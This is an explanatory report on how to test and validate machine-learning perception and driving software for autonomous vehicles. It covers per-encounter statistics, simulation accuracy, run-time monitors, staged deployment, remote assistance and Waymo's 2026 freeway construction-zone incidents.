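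Even a perfect score would have left much unproved, because SMIRK was trained and tested in a simplified simulation. The simulated pedestrians are always upright, move in straight lines at constant speed, and all have the same radar signature. The simulator generated the training images from a stationary car and labelled them exactly, whereas labels for real images are seldom exact. Scenes contain only scripted objects, so the results don't show how often SMIRK would brake for a statue or a life-size advertisement. Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

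### Why accuracy per image misleads

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5 percent of images, and misses are independent from one image to the next. At ten images a second, the probability of missing the pedestrian for a full second is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion, which is easily low enough for use in a car.

Suppose another detector finds 99 percent of pedestrians in every image of them but never finds the other 1 percent, perhaps because of their clothing or because they use wheelchairs. It fails completely in one encounter out of a hundred, and taking more images of the same person doesn't help. Its per-image miss rate is still only 1 percent, one-fifth of the first detector's.

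Real detectors fall somewhere between these extremes, and SMIRK's misses clustered in its test results. With the check switched on, it missed the pedestrian in about 1.9 percent of images where one was within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, about 0.34 percent of five-image runs would have contained two or more, but 2.3 percent did, nearly seven times as many. A requirement for runs of images, like SMIRK's, is therefore more useful than one for single images, though a five-image run lasts only half a second, much less than most encounters with a pedestrian.

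The test also has to specify when a detection comes too late. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) compare detection distance with stopping distance in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. With a reaction time of one second, a car travelling at 30 mph needs about 26 metres to stop comfortably on dry asphalt and about 51 metres on wet asphalt. If a detector first recognises a stop sign at 40 metres, the car can stop comfortably on the dry road but not on the wet one, even if the detector classifies every later image correctly.

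For these reasons, the number of encounters in a test matters more than the number of images. If a detector misses 1 percent of pedestrians, the probability that it detects all of them in 299 independent encounters is 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95 percent. So 299 encounters without a miss are just enough to claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the miss rate is below 1 percent. The same reasoning applies to miles without a crash. If the detector misses one pedestrian during the test, the same claim requires 473 encounters.

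That number applies to each subgroup for which the developer makes the claim. A test of 299 adults provides no evidence about children. Making the claim separately for four kinds of pedestrian, by day and by night, in three kinds of weather, would require 7,176 encounters without a miss, spread evenly across 24 groups. The encounters also have to differ from one another. SMIRK's verification set contains nearly 209,000 images but only three human figures, so it provides very little evidence of how the detector would handle the variety of people on real roads. A miss rate of 1 percent would still be far too high for a car that relied on one detector.

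### Choosing conditions to test

Developers can't test every combination of conditions. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction. That makes 16,856 combinations, and testing each one 299 times would take about five million encounters. A common shortcut, used to choose SMIRK's 25 scenarios, is to test every pair of conditions together at least once. This can reveal that a detector fails on children at long range, but it may miss a failure that occurs only when those children are also running.

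Coverage figures also include only the conditions that somebody thought to list. A data set can cover every listed combination of weather, light and distance and still contain no people in wheelchairs. The people who collect verification data should therefore look for realistic ways to make the model fail, not just gather more data like the developers' own.

Robustness tests alter an image whose correct answer is known, for example by adding blur, fog or a sticker on a sign. In tests by Vassilev and colleagues, poor light, such as from fog or a low sun, reduced detection of stop signs the most. The detectors did worse when something also obstructed the sign, and the effects grew with distance. Most of these tests ran in a simulator, with a qualitative check against recordings from a test vehicle, so they are better evidence of which conditions impair detection than of how often a real car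 would miss a sign.

Deliberate attacks on images are a harder test. The National Academies report that the best systems have not scored much above 70 percent accuracy on a well-known benchmark of small image changes designed to fool a network. Passing such a test doesn't show that a network can cope with rain, because rain changes far more of the image than the attacks do.

### When the car has to judge its own perception

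Detectors attach a confidence score to each object they find. The scores are calibrated if, for example, 90 percent of the detections scored at 90 percent are correct. But calibration is an average, so scores can be accurate overall and still be much too high for a particular group, such as construction workers. A more basic limit is that calibration doesn't account for missed objects, because a pedestrian the detector never found has no score.

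One way to estimate uncertainty is to run several detectors and measure how much they disagree. Vassilev and colleagues did this with five, using the spread of their scores as a proxy. If four detectors find a stop sign and the fifth doesn't, that is a reason to drive cautiously. However, all five were trained on the same public collection of photographs, so they may make the same mistakes.

Checks for unfamiliar inputs can reject familiar inputs or accept unfamiliar ones. SMIRK's check rejected an ordinary person. The National Academies describe the opposite failure. A network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so it can treat a new object as familiar if the object differs in some other way. Results also depend on how much of the image is checked. When Borg and colleagues gave the autoencoder the whole image, it showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but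 it couldn't detect the geometric shapes because the background dominated. Cropping the image to the object solved that problem. A car may therefore need separate checks for unfamiliar surroundings and unfamiliar objects.

A run-time monitor checks a component while the car is driving and triggers a response when the component's output seems unreliable. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built one using recordings of real driving. They ran a perception component on labelled images and noted conditions such as weather, street type, time of day and image contrast. Their method groups similar conditions and learns which groups tend to produce errors. Engineers can read the result, for example that the component is reliable on city streets in clear daylight with a certain contrast. They can use it before release to decide where the car may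 drive, and the monitor can use it on the road to warn that conditions have become unsuitable.

Salvi and colleagues also built a safety argument that links these error rates to the safety of a driving function. They report that their monitor improved safety more than existing monitors did on the same data, while still letting the system operate. Their evidence goes a step beyond SMIRK's because the images come from real roads. But the monitor predicts errors from the conditions it measures, and a pedestrian in unusual clothing on a clear day would not change those conditions.

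Their margins of error can also be too small, because the formula treats every image as independent. If a component makes errors in 2 percent of 10,000 images, the formula gives a margin of about 0.3 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. If those images came from only 100 encounters, and the component handled the images in each encounter either all correctly or all incorrectly, the margin would be about 2.7 points, which is larger than the error rate.

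Monitors create a trade-off between safety and usefulness. A monitor that checks ten images a second and wrongly flags one in a thousand raises 36 false alarms an hour. Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the car reacts, but then the car also reacts later to real warnings.

### Proofs, and checks on the training process

Formal verification replaces tests with a mathematical proof that a network's output always has a certain property. It has worked for small networks. Hawkins and colleagues cite a collision-avoidance network that gives steering advice to drones. Researchers proved that it produces no inconsistent alerts in certain regions of its input. That network takes a handful of numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, whereas one image from SMIRK's low-resolution camera has about 361,000 pixels.

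A typical proof about an image network shows that its answer for one picture stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. The National Academies say these proof methods don't scale to large networks. Nor can anyone prove that a detector finds every pedestrian, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

Engineers can also look for weaknesses in how they produced the network. *The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues) adapts failure mode and effects analysis, which car factories use to find weak points in manufacturing. It divides machine learning into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release, and lists what can go wrong at each step and how to prevent it. For example, collecting data may take so long that the season changes and the training images no longer match the roads. Camera and lidar recordings may be slightly out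 of sync, so that a moving cyclist appears in two places. Tests on data with the same timing error might never reveal the fault.

The team scores each possible failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores to set priorities. This can rank a fatal failure below a moderate one. On the usual scale of 1 to 10, a fatal failure that is unlikely and easy to detect might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a moderate one might score 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Teams therefore need to review the most severe failures whatever their total. Employees of the truck developer Torc Robotics and the testing company TÜV Rheinland wrote the list of failures, so it reflects practical experience. But the analysis can't replace testing, since a careful process can still produce a network that fails to detect people.

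### When one network does all the driving

An end-to-end driving network has no separate pedestrian detector to test, which affects every stage of AMLAS. In the scoping stage, engineers can't limit the network to a small part of the driving task, so it has to meet nearly all of the car's safety requirements. Engineers then have to set targets for how the car drives, such as how much room it leaves a cyclist, because the network may never output a label for cyclists.

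Driving networks also differ from detectors in their training data. People can check a detector's labels against the image, but a driving network often learns from recordings of human drivers, who don't always do the right thing. Some speed or roll through stop signs, and good drivers rarely get into the dangerous situations that the network needs to learn to recover from.

Stored images also provide a much weaker test of a driving network than of a detector. A detector's output doesn't affect the next image, so engineers can replay a recording and count the mistakes. When a driving network steers slightly differently from the human driver, every later image should change, but the recording stays the same. Small errors can add up and take the car into positions that none of the training recordings contain. To test for this, engineers need a simulator that creates realistic new images after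 each command, so the doubts about simulated data apply here too. Faults are also harder to fix, because retraining the network to handle stopped buses, for example, could change how it behaves at junctions.

Developers can train the network to output the objects it detects as well as its driving commands, so that testers can check the detections. However, a correct "pedestrian" output doesn't prove that the pedestrian affected the steering and braking. Testers can test this by removing the pedestrian from a simulated scene and seeing whether the car drives differently.

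Engineers could also add a separate emergency-braking system with its own detector and take it through all six stages, as Borg and colleagues did with SMIRK. The system would have to catch the main network's mistakes without braking for things that aren't there, and they should train its detector on different recordings from the main network's.

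## Testing the whole vehicle and widening its release in stages

A detector that passes every test on stored images can still fail in a car, because brakes take time to act, sensors get dirty, and other drivers react to what the car does. Developers therefore test the whole vehicle in stages, starting where a mistake harms nobody and ending in ordinary service.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it costs | Result that should stop progress |
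|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded drives | Changed decisions and missed objects in scenes the fleet has already met | Computing and storage | The new software misses a hazard that the old software caught |
| Simulated scenarios | Collisions in rare or dangerous situations, with many variations | Computing, and the work of building and checking the simulator | A collision that an attentive driver would have avoided |
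| Test track | How the real brakes, steering and sensors behave | Staff, dummies and track time, one run after another | The car hits a dummy that it avoided in simulation |
| Public roads with a safety operator | Situations nobody thought to simulate | Operators' wages, and some risk to the public | Takeovers show that the car would have crashed more often than the target allows |
| Driverless tests with staff aboard | Whether the car copes when nobody can take the wheel | Remote staff, recovery crews and more risk | The car fails to reach a safe stop, or blocks an ambulance |
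| Limited public service | Problems with ordinary riders, pick-ups and much higher mileage | Risk to paying passengers as well | A dangerous behaviour recurs after a fix |
| Wider operational design domain | Hazards of new roads, weather and cities | Repeating earlier stages for whatever is new | The car fails in a way the old domain never tested |

Replaying a recording can show that new software makes a different decision, but it often can't show what would have happened next, because the recorded events don't change in response.

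California law now requires part of this sequence. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules adopted in April. A company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to run a commercial service. Each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, and the company must also prepare a safety case. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash rules out only crash rates above about 60 per million miles.

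### Adding up the scenarios

Engineers can estimate a crash rate before a car has driven many miles. They list the situations that could lead to a crash, find out how often the car would meet each one, and simulate each one many times to see what share of the runs end in a crash. They multiply how often a situation occurs by its share of crashes to get its crash rate, then add the rates for all the situations to get the total.

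| Scenario | Encounters per million miles | Chance of a crash | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 |
| A pedestrian crosses | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| A school bus has stopped | 20 | 1 in 200 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 0.4 |

The total doesn't show how badly this car handles school buses. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would encounter 80 stopped buses a week and have a crash at one about every two and a half weeks. Each scenario therefore needs its own limit as well.

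Checking these probabilities on the road would take too long. To show with 95 percent confidence that the car crashes in no more than 1 in 200 encounters with a stopped bus, a fleet needs 598 such encounters without a crash. That takes about 30 million miles, or 1.2 million hours of driving at 25 mph with a paid operator. California's minimum of 50,000 miles would include about 100 cut-ins, five crossing pedestrians and one stopped bus.

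The frequencies also depend on where the car drives. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) presents a more detailed model that separates fast from slow driving and junctions from the roads between them. In each setting, the car may detect a hazard in time, detect it late or miss it. A missed hazard sometimes resolves itself, for example when the car ahead speeds up again, and a detected hazard can still cause a crash. Popov and colleagues took the frequencies from recordings of human drivers, and one of the rates they list is based on only two observations, so a total that looks precise can depend on very little data.

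The estimate omits crashes in any scenario that nobody listed. Suppose the car also reaches a deeply flooded lane twice per million miles, and one time in four it drives in and crashes. The true rate is then 0.9 crashes per million miles, but the estimate is still 0.4. Simulating another million cut-ins would make the 0.2 in the first row more precise, but the estimate would still omit the flood. Waymo's flooded-road recall may be a real example, though outsiders can't tell whether its engineers had listed the scenario.

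Engineers can use road tests to estimate roughly how often a vehicle will meet types of difficulty that the tests missed. They sort the difficult encounters from a test programme into types and count the types that occurred only once. If 12 of 1,000 encounters were the only one of their type, about 1.2 percent of future difficult encounters will probably be of types that didn't occur in the programme. This method, which I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates the combined frequency of the unseen types but not how dangerous they are. It works only if the test drives resemble the planned service.

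### How well simulation predicts the road

A simulated crash rate is only as accurate as the simulator. The car's brakes and tyres have to behave realistically, its sensors have to receive realistic data, and the other road users have to react as people do.

Waymo takes its simulated scenarios from public-road logs and test-track logs or builds them from scratch, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). Its collision-avoidance programme tests the system in thousands of situations that require immediate braking or steering. To decide whether the system passes, Waymo compares its collisions, and its injury-causing collisions, with those of a simulated attentive driver, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). Changing how quickly that driver responds makes the test harder or easier, so a pass means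 little unless readers know the settings. Waymo keeps its specific scenarios and metrics private.

Waymo researchers Scanlon and colleagues (2022) did publish results from a related study. They reconstructed fatal crashes in simulation and replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake with either Waymo's software or the attentive-driver model. In 16 simulations, the attentive-driver model avoided 10 collisions (62.5 percent) and Waymo's software avoided 12 (75 percent). This difference is too small to show that the software is better than an attentive driver. The results also depend on the simulator, because nobody could check them by repeating a fatal crash with a real car.

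Most simulated driving is uneventful, so finding crashes takes many runs. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated drivers to create dangerous situations. Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 is close enough to cause a crash. If the trained drivers make such cut-ins 1,000 times as common, about one cut-in in ten causes a crash, and the researchers count each crash as a thousandth of one. The estimate is still 1 in 10,000, but it takes far fewer runs. They reported that this was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing, including in trials where a real car on a track responded to virtual traffic. The estimate is still wrong if the traffic model is wrong; for example, it will be half what it should be if real drivers make close cut-ins twice as often as the model assumes.

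More recent simulators themselves use learned components. One such component is a generative world model, a network that produces the camera images a car would see after each of its actions. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports two checks of such a simulator on 90 events. When the simulated car followed the path a human driver had taken, it completed all 90, so the simulator wasn't creating failures by itself. The researchers also gave the planning software both real images and the simulator's versions of them. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the go-or-stop decision matched in 99.0 percent of frames.

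These are good results, but the remaining 1 percent could matter a lot. If the frames were spread evenly over the 90 events, a wrong decision through nearly all of one event could account for it. Each simulation also starts only 1.2 seconds before the event, and other road users follow their recorded paths. The simulator therefore can't show whether a driver behind would have braked in time if the car had stopped unexpectedly.

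*Sim2Val* (2025) compares simulation with real driving more directly. The researchers took events such as junctions, bends and stops from road tests of an end-to-end system. They replayed two seconds of each recording and then let the software drive in simulation for eight more. Simulated scores on measures such as how well the car kept to the centre of its lane correlated closely with the real car's scores. Engineers can use such a correlation to reduce road testing. With a correlation of 0.8, a large number of simulations can cut the number of road events needed for a given precision by up to 64 percent (0.8 squared). That saving applies to the measure tested, so a saving for lane-keeping may not carry over to something as different as avoiding a child.

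Simulators do worse near the limits of a vehicle's grip. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes tests of J-turns, in which a reversing car spins round to face the way it is travelling. The researchers used simulation to choose low-risk conditions for the real car, then compared the simulated and real results. The simulator gave 3.5 to 11 times the real peak sideways acceleration but only about a tenth of the real peak roll. An engineer who relied on it could badly underestimate the risk of a rollover. An emergency swerve can also bring a robotaxi near the limits of its grip.

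Track tests are most useful for checking the simulator. Twenty runs without a collision are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 percent, so they can't show that the rate is as low as 1 in 10,000. But if the real car takes three metres longer to stop than the simulated one in the same scenario, every simulated braking test needs correcting.

Success on a public simulator isn't enough either. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) notes that many driving studies test software only in CARLA, an open-source simulator, or with methods such as replaying recordings, without letting it drive a full-size car. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark of unfamiliar driving situations, doesn't claim that its results transfer directly to real roads. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that software that does well in simulation can still fail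 because of local traffic culture and small differences in how people drive.

Simulation can predict ordinary driving fairly closely, but none of these checks compares a predicted crash rate with the actual rate on the road. A developer can make that comparison by recording its prediction before release. If the scenario estimate of 0.4 crashes per million miles were right, a fleet would have about two crashes in 5 million miles. The chance of six or more would be only about one in 60, so a developer that saw that many should assume the estimate is wrong.

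### What a safety operator prevents, and what that hides

Public-road testing exposes the car to situations that nobody simulated, with a safety operator ready to take over. The operator's job gets harder as the system improves. If a car needs help once every 10,000 miles and averages 25 mph, its operator waits 400 hours, or ten working weeks, between emergencies. Nascimento and colleagues list delayed responses and declining vigilance among the weaknesses of human fallback. Both Uber's and Avride's operators failed to prevent crashes.

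People supervising an automated car can watch the road and still fail to prevent a crash. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track until it failed to avoid an obstacle. Although they had been told about the system's limits, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed while looking straight at the obstacle. Many had apparently come to expect the car to avoid it. These were ordinary drivers. Trained operators may do better, but their training has to overcome the same expectation.

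A good operator creates a different problem, because the crashes they prevent don't appear in the record. Suppose operators catch 95 of every 100 errors that would otherwise cause a crash, and the test fleet has one crash per million miles. Without operators, the same software would have 20 crashes per million miles.

Developers can estimate these hidden crashes by simulating what would have happened if the operator hadn't taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles in the Phoenix area, nearly all with an operator. The cars were in 18 actual collisions or minor contacts, and simulation predicted that operators had prevented another 29, or 62 percent of the combined total.

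That count depends on assumptions about how other people would react. If the simulated car brakes for a pedestrian after the point where the operator took over, the developer has to estimate whether the driver behind would have stopped in time. Waymo uses models of human reactions based on real collisions and near-collisions. Assuming a slightly slower response can turn a near miss into a crash, so a developer should repeat each simulation with a range of response times and count the doubtful cases against the release.

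Outsiders may learn less about operator takeovers from the measures California DMV adopted in April than from the old disengagement reports. Data on immobilised vehicles and hard braking, for example, would not include cases where an operator gently steered the car out of danger.

### What remote assistance can and can't do

Driverless cars still get help from people. Waymo says that its remote agents answer requests from the cars but don't drive or continuously monitor them, and that the cars can reject the agents' advice. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

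This is fast enough to help a stationary car, but not to prevent a sudden crash. If an agent abroad takes three seconds to read and answer a question, a car moving at 40 mph travels about 63 metres before the answer arrives. In a letter to the companies, Senator Markey's office cites research finding that a 300-millisecond delay can reduce driving performance. That finding applies most directly to people who steer a car remotely. The agent in Michigan was advising a stationary Waymo, and the problem was the agent's wrong answer, that a school bus had no active signals, rather than the delay.

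Agents can also help after a crash. When a Waymo hit a pupil in Santa Monica, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. Moving a car after a collision can be dangerous, as the Cruise crash showed, so an agent first needs to know where the injured person is.

The number of agents is another limit. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo had about 70 on duty worldwide for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars. That may be enough on a normal day, when few cars need help at once. But in December 2025 a large power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic (Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026)). Waymo said afterwards that its cars can treat a dark signal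 as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation, and that the outage had caused a spike in requests. If 1,000 cars send requests at once and each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents need about seven minutes to reach the last car. Developers should therefore test a city-wide failure separately, because tests of one car at one dark signal won't reveal the queue.

None of the seven companies that Senator Markey questioned disclosed how often its remote assistance agents intervene. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate how accurate the agents have to be or tell whether a fleet is becoming less dependent on them.

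### Opening the freeways

Driverless tests with employees as passengers have no operator and carry no members of the public. People outside the car are still at risk, so the developer should already have evidence that the car can drive safely without an operator. A limited public service then adds mileage and variety. The developer can restrict the number of cars, hours, speeds and weather, then relax one restriction at a time so it can tell which change caused a new problem.

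A company entering a new city usually goes back several stages. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that Waymo planned to begin there by mapping streets and testing with specialist drivers. In California, a company must amend its permit to make any of seven kinds of change, from the level of automation to the days of operation. Inside Global Tech explains that each change brings extra mileage and safety-case requirements. These requirements discourage hasty expansion, but they could also delay useful changes.

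Waymo's freeway service shows that a staged release can leave problems undiscovered. The company began driverless freeway trips with employees in Phoenix in January 2024 and opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. NHTSA records that Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered construction lanes by driving between cones, and Waymo imposed restrictions again.

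Waymo resumed freeway operations with new software on 25 June, and passenger rides returned in late July (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction closure near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California banned Waymo from freeways on 11 November (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo continued testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel, in effect returning to the operator stage.

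Nearly two years of employee rides hadn't prevented these failures. Employees may have encountered few closures, or closures with different layouts. The software may also have changed since the earlier stages. The National Academies note that most safety rules require manufacturers to retest a system after changing it, and expect learned components to need more of these retesting requirements.

### How to test a fix

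The test begins by reproducing the failure. Engineers load the recordings from Burlingame into the simulator and run the old software. If the simulated car stays out of the construction zone, the simulator is missing whatever caused the failure, and a pass by the new software would not show that the fix works. If the car drives in, engineers can change one thing at a time to find out whether it failed to recognise the closure or gave too much priority to avoiding something else. The two causes need different fixes, and Waymo's filing allowed for either or both.

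Engineers should then test variants of the incidents. The Phoenix cars passed signs on a ramp, while the Bay Area cars drove between cones from the next lane, so a fix for one might not work for the other. The tests should vary the spacing of the cones, the light, the rain, the position of the workers and which signs are missing. Engineers should keep some variants from the people writing the fix. The June software improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. The incident with the police cars suggests testing the same response where there are no roadworks. In the school-bus case, Waymo installed its November fix before meeting the Austin district in December 2025 to review data on different light patterns. Ideally, a developer collects such data before installing a fix.

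The engineers then run the old and new software on the same scenarios to check that nothing else got worse. Suppose the old version crashes in 50 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one in 45. The new version has five fewer crashes overall, but it may have fixed 25 and caused 20 others. The engineers need to examine those 20, especially any that could kill someone. For example, a car that gives construction zones more priority might brake too hard for a stray cone and be hit from behind. *Fail2Drive* uses a similar comparison, pairing each unfamiliar situation with a familiar one at the same place and in the same traffic to isolate the effect of one change.

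Before releasing the fix, the company should decide what result on the road would count as success. A month without incidents is a poor measure, because the cars may meet few closures in that time. The Burlingame incident happened more than three months after passenger rides resumed in late July. A better target would be fewer than one wrongful entry per 1,000 encounters with a closure. Showing this at 95 percent confidence takes about 3,000 encounters, at many different closures, without a wrongful entry. The company also needs a way to detect failures that nobody reports, such as comparing each car's route with the road authority's record of closures.

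Until the fix meets that target, the company should restrict the cars or put operators back in them, and whenever an operator takes over, simulate what the car would have done otherwise. Waymo refused to stop driving during Austin's school bus hours, which led Koopman to ask, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, what should make a company stand down when there is documented proof that its cars are breaking traffic law. When a company stands down, people lose rides and some may travel with worse drivers. But restricting the cars for a few hours on school days causes much less disruption than closing the whole service, and it protects children while the company finds out whether its fix works.

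The restriction also needs checking. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo imposed flood restrictions in April 2026 but had to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were still entering flooded streets. California will keep its freeways closed to Waymo's driverless cars until the company shows that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The reported conditions don't include a permitted failure rate, so Waymo and the state could disagree about whether the next fix has worked.
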